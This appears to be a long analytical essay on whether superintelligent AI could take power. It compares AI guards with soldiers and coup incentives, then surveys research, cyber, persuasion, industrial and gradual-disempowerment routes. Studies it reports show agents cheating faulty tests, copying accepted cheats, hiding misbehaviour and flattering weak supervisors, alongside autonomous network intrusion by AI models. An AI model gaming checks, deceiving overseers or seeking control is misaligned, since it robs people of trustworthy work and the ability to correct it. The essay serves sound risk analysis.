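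Still, a 2% risk of a coup each year becomes a nearly two-in-three chance over fifty years. Countries can tolerate this risk because they can recover from a coup, and most military governments have eventually handed power back or lost it. A takeover by superintelligent AI might be permanent, so AI systems guarding humans against one would have to be far more reliable than the average army.

### Why the stronger servant obeys

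In a 1996 article, the political scientist Peter Feaver gave the standard statement of the problem, which is that civilians want an army strong enough to do anything they ask and obedient enough to do only what they authorise. The usual solutions combine several reasons for an army to obey, and some of these reasons apply to AI much more than others.

One reason is that soldiers find it hard to act together. In *Seizing Power*, Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and concluded that a coup is mostly a coordination problem. Each officer wants to be on the winning side, and which side wins depends on what the other officers do. So the plotters try to convince everyone that the army has already joined them, a bluff that Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

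The bluff often fails. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, with a regiment of the Foreign Legion in the lead. De Gaulle ordered the troops not to obey the generals, conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, and the revolt collapsed within days. But control of broadcasting does not guarantee success. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, which failed although soldiers had taken over the state broadcaster.

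Copies of a single AI model might have much less trouble coordinating than human guards. Each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself, and thousands of them could exchange messages in seconds. This would also help them agree not to rebel, but people could no longer count on confusion among the guards to protect them.

Rulers can make it harder for their forces to coordinate against them by dividing those forces. Saudi Arabia, for example, keeps a National Guard separate from its army. The AI equivalent would be to have models from competing companies watch each other. This helps only if the models have different weaknesses and can't gain more by colluding. Companies that train on similar text with similar methods may produce models with similar weaknesses.

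External enemies can also keep an army loyal, because a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, put this into a model. Let ruling be worth 1 to the general and serving the ruler be worth *b*. He has a chance *p* of defeating the enemy and a chance *q* of succeeding in a coup, and attempting the coup costs him *c*. Loyalty is then worth *pb* to him and a coup *pq* − *c*, so he rebels only if

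*p*(*q* − *b*) > *c*.

Suppose a coup would succeed 80% of the time, ruling is worth 1 to the general and serving 0.5, and he rebels only if he expects to gain more than 0.1. Against a weak enemy whom he would beat 80% of the time, his expected gain is 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.24, so he rebels. Against a strong enemy whom he would beat only 25% of the time, it is 0.075, so he stays loyal. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a serious threat can make it safer to have a strong army, as long as the ruler knows how serious the threat is. If the general knows more than the ruler does, the ruler may overestimate the enemy and give him enough troops to make a coup worthwhile.

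An AI system that could defeat any opponent would have values of *p* and *q* close to 1. It would then rebel whenever 1 − *b* was greater than *c*, that is, unless serving gave it nearly everything it wanted or it would lose a great deal by rebelling. A foreign enemy would not deter it, although a rival AI system of equal strength might.

Governments raise *b* mainly through pay, pensions and status. AI systems have no use for a pension, but people might be able to offer some of them computing power or a promise not to delete them, which the system would have to trust. Some economists think that armies overthrow new democracies because they expect elected governments to cut their budgets later. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it within a year would have a similar reason for distrust, and the commitment problem would then be that humans cannot make a believable promise.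 McMahon and Slantchev doubt this explanation of coups, since the army's continuing ability to stage one gives the government a reason to keep paying.

Rulers also choose guards who have a stake in the regime, as Saddam Hussein did when he filled Iraq's security services with fellow Sunni Arabs. AI systems don't belong to a sect or region. Their training on human writing might give them something like a shared culture with people, but nobody knows how much that would matter in a conflict.

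Finally, many soldiers obey for the reason Hume gave, that they believe the government has a right to command them. Researchers have found that a government's legitimacy, the strength of civil society and a country's history of coups strongly predict whether it will have a coup, VOA reports. Mali, for example, had four attempts within a decade after having none for twenty years. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, says the main norm in democracies is that civilians have "the right to be wrong". A general who thinks a withdrawal is foolish may say so, but must still carry it out.

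The belief that people have a right to decide, even when they are wrong, is probably the most useful norm for AI, because people would be wrong more often than a system that surpassed them. Pay, rival forces and foreign enemies make rebellion unattractive to a guard who might otherwise want it, but these restraints would weaken as AI systems became stronger. The norm would not have to weaken, because it affects what the guard wants.

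### A guard that wants to serve

McMahon and Slantchev exclude from their model any general who would not rebel even if he were certain to win, because he would make the model uninteresting. They note that he would stay loyal however competent and well armed he was. For AI, however, this is the most important case, because such loyalty does not depend on anyone being able to stop a rebellion.

An AI system of this kind would add to its principal's power. If equally capable and willing AI systems defended a country against hostile AI, it would hardly matter that the citizens were weaker than the attacker. Countries already rely on their armed forces for defence, not on their leaders' ability to fight. Even if Tivy's first premise is true, AI could then surpass humans in every capability without threatening their position.

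Willingness also has a practical advantage. A system that is only restrained has a reason to look for gaps, and people have to find every gap first. A willing system would report the gaps, and would want its developers to correct any flaw in its motives that might lead it to disobey. Developers can also test AI far more thoroughly than al-Salih could test his recruits. They can run the same system through thousands of staged temptations, change its training and repeat the tests.

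Tivy's mercenary comparison doesn't address this possibility. He treats alignment as a separate scheme and argues separately that it may be impossible, so premise 3 applies only to AI systems that obey because other agents are strong enough to make them.

But a system that "wants to serve" people might want whatever is good for them, or it might want to carry out what they decide. The first kind would overrule voters whenever it thought they were making a serious mistake, leaving them well treated but without power. Only the second would keep them in power, because it would carry out their decisions even when it thought they were wrong. It would presumably need some limits, since a system that did anything its principal decided would help a principal who wanted to enslave everyone else.

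*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. For the public to keep power, AI systems would have to be loyal to offices and procedures, as the American army was in 1951, rather than to whoever was giving the orders.

### Motives that training gets wrong

Developers shape AI systems largely by rewarding behaviour, but different motives can produce the same behaviour. A system that has learned to please whoever is grading it may behave exactly like one whose goal is to carry out people's decisions, at least while someone is grading. Likewise, al-Salih's Mamluks would have passed any loyalty test he gave them, because he was the one giving it.

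*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* gives some evidence that minor misbehaviour can lead to broader bad motives. Models that learned to cheat on tasks during training also did worse on other alignment tests, including some in which they could take harmful actions as agents. However, two publicly released models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment on the same tests. Penalising bad behaviour does not reliably remove it, since models sometimes learn to hide it instead.

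This objection is serious, but it does not make AI systems like mercenaries. A mercenary arrives with his own interests, whereas an AI system gets its aims from training. People may not find out whether that training worked until the system has a real chance to take over. Machiavelli made a similar point about the mercenary John Hawkwood.

### Copies that fail together

A state that used one AI model for all its guards would depend heavily on that model's training. Suppose each guard has a 5% chance of being disloyal. If the loyalties of a hundred guards are independent, there is practically no chance that most of them are disloyal. If the guards are all copies of one model and share any flaw it has, the chance could be as high as 5%.

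Agents can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that tested whether cheating spreads among them. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and instructions not to use tricks to get past the tests. Agents could submit correct code that failed, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

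Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments they could open a record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
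|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and put one agent that always cheated in each network. The share of the others who cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

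So AI guards that read each other's work are not independent, and one guard's misconduct could change what the others do even if nothing went wrong in their training. This somewhat resembles a coup, in which officers join because they think others already have. But officers fear being on the losing side, whereas the agents often wrote that the cheat was permissible because it had been accepted before. They may also have copied it because it was the only code they had seen pass.

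The experiments did not measure loyalty. No agent had the chance to gain power at its user's expense, and many may have thought they were doing what was expected of them. Among agents with no examples to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. The cheating looks more like misplaced obedience than rebellion, although it broke an explicit rule.

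The habit of cheating also faded. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

Copies of one model did not always behave alike either. In the first round of the team experiment, every agent was gpt-5.6-luna, but a third cheated and the rest did not. That model accounted for four-fifths of the agents in the study, so the results may not hold for other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Better training may explain this, but Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5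 did.

Honest agents could stop much of the spread if they spoke up early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. In a similar case, Google DeepMind told 100 agents not to cheat and 14% did anyway, as The Next Web reports in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About 24% acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak, but they had no tools to stop the others. The agents did not all fail together, and the honest ones might have done more good with the power to block a result, the kind of power a ruler gives a second armed force.

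### Work that the principal cannot judge

A minister who can't assess a battle plan can still see that the enemy has taken a city, and can dismiss the general. Much of AI's work for a government would not produce such clear results. If it recommended a tax reform that went badly ten years later, people might never learn whether the advice had been careless, dishonest or unlucky.

Training has the same weakness. Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* describes how a stronger system trained by a weaker AI supervisor can learn to satisfy the supervisor instead of solving the problem, because the supervisor rewards work it can't fully check. People who trained a system much more capable than themselves would risk the same result. Even if the system was willing to serve them at first, training might teach it to flatter them instead.

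They could ask other AI systems to check the work. Encouragingly, Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, even though it was the same model that cheated so often as a worker. Copies of a model may therefore fail in one role and do well in another. But a defence plan with a subtle weakness would be much harder to catch than code written to fool a single test, which is fairly easy to recognise.

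Researchers could also examine the system itself. Vaid measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent with explicit permission to cheat. Seeing a cheat labeled as accepted moved the model to 0.49, and seeing the same cheat unlabeled moved it to 0.35, though the margins of error overlap. Researchers can roughly detect whether a small model treats something as permitted, but to trust a superintelligent guard, they would need to know whether it would still obey when nobody could force it to.

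## How superior intelligence could become decisive capability

A disloyal AI is dangerous only if it is also strong, and superior intelligence alone may not give it the means to act. Tivy connects intelligence to power in the last two premises, arguing that humans owe their position to organised general intelligence (5) and that AI could become better at it in practice (6). Testing these premises requires asking where human dominance comes from and how superior intelligence could give AI control of machines, factories and energy.

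### What human dominance rests on

Individual intelligence only partly explains how humans became so powerful. People with modern-sized brains have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago and building steam engines about 300 years ago. Their accumulated knowledge grew enormously in that time, even though their brains hardly changed.

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. Both groups ate a fern called nardoo, which slowly harms people if it is prepared wrongly, and the explorers don't seem to have known how to prepare it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were not stupid, but they lacked knowledge that the locals had built up over centuries.

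Power depends much more on organisation than on numbers. Around 1900, about a thousand senior civil servants governed nearly 300 million people in British India, with the help of Indian soldiers and clerks who followed their orders.

AI systems could acquire some of these advantages more easily than others. They learn much of humanity's knowledge from written text, but they miss what nobody has written down, such as the noise a particular pump makes before it fails. Their numbers grow whenever someone runs more copies. How well they can organise is much less clear, so premise 6 could be in doubt even if premise 5 is right.

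### The objection that intelligence is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate about AI should focus on power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*). A system could pass every test and still have no power if it had no access to anything it could change. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

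That last claim holds only while the AI helps, and Tivy, in the mercenary premise, disputes that it will. The claim also treats people as a single party. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that AI adds to the power of people who are already privileged, so "people with AI" might mean a few people with a great deal of AI.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that the cleverest people rarely rule. He writes that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived, and that if it means skill with abstract ideas, we would expect physicists to run the world. Patel thinks presidents are powerful because millions of people consider the government legitimate and cooperate with it, a view close to Hume's. He adds that developers currently make AI smarter by training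 it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these has little to do with gaining power.

But this compares humans only with each other, and they differ fairly little in intelligence. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who earns the most, yet hardly anyone of average height plays professionally. Likewise, intelligence may have little effect on which humans rule, but no chimpanzee has ever governed humans. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, similarly argues that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

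Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will open a gap that large in most kinds of work. In slides about their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that most tasks are not like chess, where more calculation let machines far surpass people. He and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, where so much depends on chance. The AI Futures Project replies that there is no reason for the limit to be at the level of today's best humans. In 1980, someone might have put the limit of political forecasting at the level of professional pundits, but skilled amateurs later beat them.

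### From clever individuals to organisations

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, without any single AI outwitting the world, which is not very reassuring for humans. Patel reasons from the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor. Britain, however, had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire.

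A reader who replied to his essay went further, arguing that a single AI system could combine talents that human groups have to find in different people, since a brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics. Thousands of nearly identical copies of that system could also pursue the same goals. A company has to find and train each good engineer separately, but it can run as many copies of a good model as its computers allow.

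This suggests that the fair comparison is between AI organisations and human ones. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, doubt that AGI will lead to a truly post-human bureaucracy, and they compare some forecasts about AGI to alchemy, with AGI as a solvent for human institutions. Besides clever officials, a bureaucracy has files, procedures, and a public used to following its decisions. But AI systems might not need to build these from scratch if they could take over the work inside a ministry that already had them.

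Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that the economist Glen Weyl argues superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems. If so, people already live with organisations far more capable than any individual. But those organisations are made of people, who can refuse an order, resign or strike. An organisation of AI systems would avoid that weakness only if it could also do without people outside it. At present, people control something it needs at every step from thinking to material strength.

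### Research

A lead in thinking should show first in research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that AI's total cognitive labour was growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. To see why this matters, suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do, and that AI research grows tenfold each year while human research grows by 4%. Total research then grows by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second, and more than fivefold in the third.

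The main bottleneck is experiments, which people carry out at the pace of the physical world. If a share *s* of a project consists of work that AI cannot speed up, and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If AI does 80% of a project's work 1,000 times faster but can't speed up the other 20%, the project still takes about a fifth as long as before. If it can't speed up half the work, the project takes about half as long. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than particle physics or drug development, which rely more on physical experiments. Better simulations would reduce the number of experiments needed, and robots could run many of the rest.

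### Software

Skill with software can let an AI system use things that other people own, because computers run banks, factories and power grids. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*. Zero Energy simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive research. In earlier tests, the institute had deliberately left a way in for models to find. This time it left none, and security experts reviewed the design.

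*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 attempts it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt was about $168, so a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts, while no government could hire that many expert hackers for the same amount.

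The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in public versions. No security team was watching the network or fighting back, so the test measured whether a model could get in but not whether it could stay there once people noticed. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though they still had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

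Progress has still been fast. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In February the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts take, was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then exceeded that trend.

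Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% to 17% in each of the first three categories.

People still have two main protections against cyberattacks. Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find and fix weaknesses, though this protection would weaken if they relied entirely on AI systems they could not trust. Owners can also disconnect a machine that an intruder has taken over, but they would be much more reluctant to do so if it ran a hospital or a power grid.

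### Persuasion

An AI system might persuade people to hand over what it can't seize. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled humans persuade people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the tests on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

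| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No human persuader in these comparisons beat AI's average by more than chance could explain.

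In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but giving away a few pence is a much smaller sacrifice than a minister would make by giving up control of the army.

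AI seems to have won by producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive each group was, and people could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. A lead that comes from speed still counts as practical superiority, but it might not help an AI system in a face-to-face meeting or a slow exchange of letters.

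The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations.

People control their own attention at this step. Participants in Hackenburg's opinion tests were recruited and paid, and their conversations usually lasted about 14 minutes. Voters can end a conversation whenever they like, and they have friends, newspapers and parties they already trust. This protection would weaken if they relied on AI for most of their news and advice, especially if the same few companies supplied the AI to all sides.

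### Command of organisations

An AI would gain control of a ministry more quickly by running it than by persuading people one at a time. Law and custom give people control over whether this happens, because only people can hold most offices, sign treaties or give lawful orders to troops.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to reorganise around it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years. Narayanan notes that the profession is likely to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. He also cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

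The AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users determine how fast AI is adopted, and often don't wait for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI every day or several times a week. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, so current use may be higher. But asking AI for advice is very different from giving it command, and neither side's figures measure how often officials overrule the advice they get.

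People could hand over command to AI without changing the law. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems in effect make decisions when they determine which options people see, even if a human formally has the last word. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, even in Narayanan's account of the future, AI would make most of the decisions now made by a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. Such an executive would stay in charge only if he could judge the results and replace the system, as a shareholder must be able to do with a hired manager.

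### The closed industrial loop

Tivy thinks AI could eventually do without people's cooperation. Ordinary software can't, because it depends on people to build and repair the computers it runs on. As he puts it, "If our culture collapsed, so would our software stack." He describes a closed loop in which AI-controlled robots mine and refine ore, make it into parts, and use the parts to build more robots, computers and power stations. The computers and power stations keep the AI running, so no step needs a human.

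Automated factories that make everything they need could grow much faster than factories that still depend on people for even one essential part. Suppose a group of fully self-sufficient factories could double in size every year. After ten years, it would be about a thousand times as large. But if every robot needed one part that only people could make, and people increased their output of that part by 5% a year, the factories could grow by only about 63% in those ten years, even if every other part were made automatically.

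The supply chain for computer chips has many bottlenecks. The most advanced chips require machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and each machine contains about 100,000 components from suppliers around the world. Chipmakers also depend on very pure quartz from a few mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene shut the mines for about two weeks in 2024, but stocks of quartz helped manufacturers get through the closure. A bottleneck may therefore give people little leverage until stocks run out.

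AI could design around some of the inputs that human suppliers control. A less efficient chip might need neither ASML's lithography machines nor unusually pure quartz, and AIs running an economy might accept such a chip if they valued independence more than profit. Large stockpiles, simpler designs and robots that could make any part at moderate cost would together remove most of human suppliers' leverage.

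Progress in robotics depends partly on whether robots are limited more by their intelligence or by their bodies. Tivy thinks intelligence is the main limit on factory automation. One way to check this for a given job is to have a person control the robot remotely. Surgeons already do delicate operations this way, so those robots' bodies are good enough for that work. If a skilled operator could not fix a leaking pipe with a robot's hands, a smarter AI system would probably fail too until engineers built better hands.

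Driving supports Tivy fairly well, since ordinary cars were already good enough for human drivers. Five driverless cars completed a desert course of more than 130 miles in 2005, but driverless taxis did not carry paying passengers in cities until many years later. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay largely to safety, because developers could not let cars learn from crashes on public roads. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, and concludes that future AI could learn much faster. Both could be right about driving, but safety would probably delay factory robots less, since a robot that breaks a few parts while it learns does much less harm than a car that hits people.

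Securing its own energy and maintenance would be among an AI's last steps towards decisive capability. Staff at a power station or a grid control centre can cut off a data centre within minutes, and technicians inside it replace failed equipment. Robots that could do the technicians' work, with solar panels and batteries on site, would remove both kinds of human control. The robots would also have to defend the site, because people could still cut its cables or bomb it.

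### Why the need for human labour matters

As long as the loop stays open, people can bargain by refusing to work, which is part of what Khan calls holding power. How much leverage this gives them depends on which side would run out of supplies first. If the machines had a two-year stock of a human-made part, but the people who made it depended on an AI-run food system with a two-week stock, the people would have to give in long before the machines stopped.

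Automation also changes how many workers must agree to a strike for it to be effective. A strike by millions of workers is hard to organise but hard to break. If only 5,000 technicians were still needed, each would have great leverage, but an employer could more easily pay them well, watch them or train substitutes. If they were very well paid, they might have no wish to bargain for anyone else. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. Supervisors and military controllers kept many flights running, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of the strikers.

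An AI system might also gain power without automating all the physical work it depends on, because people often work for those who rule them. With money, it could hire people to run mines, and each worker might take the job even if they would all be better off if everyone refused. Replacing the workers with robots would remove the risk that they might someday act together against it.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. People would have more power to insist on the better outcome if their work were still needed when the choice arose.

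### Which abilities the tests cover

Organised general intelligence includes planning, acting, and coordinating many agents and resources. The evidence from late 2026 covers the first two much better than the third. The AI Security Institute tested planning and action over several hours, with a clear goal and no responding opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion in single conversations. AI's speed gave it a large practical advantage in those conversations, and its break-ins were cheap.

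None of these tests put a large team of AI agents in charge of a budget, staff and suppliers for months while rivals tried to ruin its plans. Vaid's networks of 256 agents come closest to testing organisation, but the agents worked on short programming problems, and bad habits spread among them. The tests also didn't require AI to keep a mine, a chip factory or a power station running. Premise 6 is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weakest on organisation, the source of much of the human advantage according to premise 5. A more direct test would have AI systems run a manufacturing company for a year in competition with companies run by people.

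## How humans could lose power without a revolt

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of such replacements, even if no AI system ever tried to take power. Each step only has to save money, so a company can hand its invoices to AI one year and its hiring the next without ever finding out whether AI could run the whole business. Tivy's displacement story, in which generals and chief executives replace slow people with fast machines, doesn't explain why voters would let this happen. The idea of gradual disempowerment is an attempt to explain it.

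### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people some of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this alignment, a term they apply to whole societies as well as AI systems. People maintain it partly through explicit controls, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It is also maintained implicitly, because institutions need people. A government that lets its workers go hungry collects less tax, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their neighbours even where nobody can vote.

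Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. In their example, a customer gets her coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has been about 60% of it for over a century. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what the economy produces.

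The explicit controls would weaken too, because many of them depend on people being needed as workers or customers. A strike achieves little if AI can do the job, and a company loses nothing when people without incomes boycott it. AI would also be better than people at pursuing the rewards that already lead companies to harm people. A company that earns more when users spend longer on its app could use AI to work out what would keep each of them on it when they should be asleep.

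Competition would push firms to replace people with AI. Suppose a person costs $5,000 a month and an AI worker that does the same job costs $1,000. With $10,000 a month, one firm employs a person and five AI workers, while its rival runs ten AI workers and gets two-thirds more done. Investors will prefer the rival, even if they would be sorry to see the person lose the job.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Many harmful ideas have spread widely, but a movement that ruins or kills its followers eventually runs out of them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves, an ideology could survive without any human believers.

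Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence both the governments expected to restrain them and the public opinion expected to restrain those governments. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and attitudes. A remedy in one system can also weaken people's position in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they rely on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government protects them from AI propaganda, it gains more control over what they hear.

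The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say, or absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs. People might get little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would give workers little reason to object while their leverage was greatest.

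### One state, step by step

Imagine a rich parliamentary democracy with 400,000 civil servants. Its ministers first use AI for advice on what a bill would do, then to draft bills, and eventually to find out what existing law requires. At this stage almost anyone in government can reverse the change. A minister can ignore the advice, officials still know how to draft a bill, and the opposition can consult its own experts. But ministers who follow good advice tend to do better than those who don't, so fewer ministers ignore it each year.

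AI then takes over administration. It assesses tax returns, grants building permits and decides who gets disability benefits. The government doesn't have to dismiss anybody. If 8% of its civil servants leave each year and it hires no replacements, about 174,000 remain after ten years and 75,000 after twenty. Young people expect this and train for other careers.

Parliament and the cabinet could still reverse this step, but only by recruiting and training people for years while permit applications piled up. A clerk who thought a rule was cruel could once interpret it generously or tell a newspaper, but few clerks are left. Members of parliament can hold an inquiry, but the rules have become so complicated that members need AI to understand what they are investigating.

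The state then automates its police and army, largely because rival states are automating theirs. Protesters lose much of their power, since AI that monitors everyone's messages can help the police stop a march before it forms. Reversing these changes now depends on whoever commands the automated forces, and on whether those forces obey.

Finally, as wages shrink, the government comes to rely on taxing AI companies instead of citizens, and it pays every citizen an allowance. Like a state funded by oil, it then has less reason to bargain with the public. Voters can still elect a party that promises to reverse these changes, but that party would need AI officials to carry out its orders and AI companies to keep paying for the allowance. Ministers and the companies' owners could reverse them more easily, but they would have the least reason to do so.

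This story depends on people accepting every step, and they might not. England and the United States still have juries, which are slow and made up of amateurs, and neither country abolished them to compete better in the world wars. A country could likewise keep human judges. How many such exceptions it could make would depend on how far it fell behind its rivals, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate this.

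### Whether anyone would stay in charge

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that income would not disappear along with wages, because somebody would own the machines. If AI systems can't own property, everything they earn goes to human owners. If they can own property, competition from cheap new copies might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Human owners would also have most of the money to spend on books, films and news, so they would keep much of their influence over culture.

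Davidson asks how the few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if alignment were solved, in the sense that AI did what its users intended. He points out that each of them could ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser where events were heading. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

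He also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. He argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to delegate to AI that was less selfish and more competent could be a grave mistake. This is a good point about welfare, but whether people would also keep their power depends on whether they could take the decisions back.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun. But in the imagined democracy, the early steps were the easiest to reverse and the least alarming, so waiting could make the response much harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change as it happens, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex legislation has become.

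Davidson found one scenario more convincing than he expected. In it, many companies sell AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and stop wanting to hear about the distant future. They also start to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own aims, partly because this belief excuses what they are already doing. Those who object use AI less and become poorer relative to everyone else. But Davidson doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because people would have millions of AI systems working to fix it. Those systems would probably either succeed or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be a more familiar danger.

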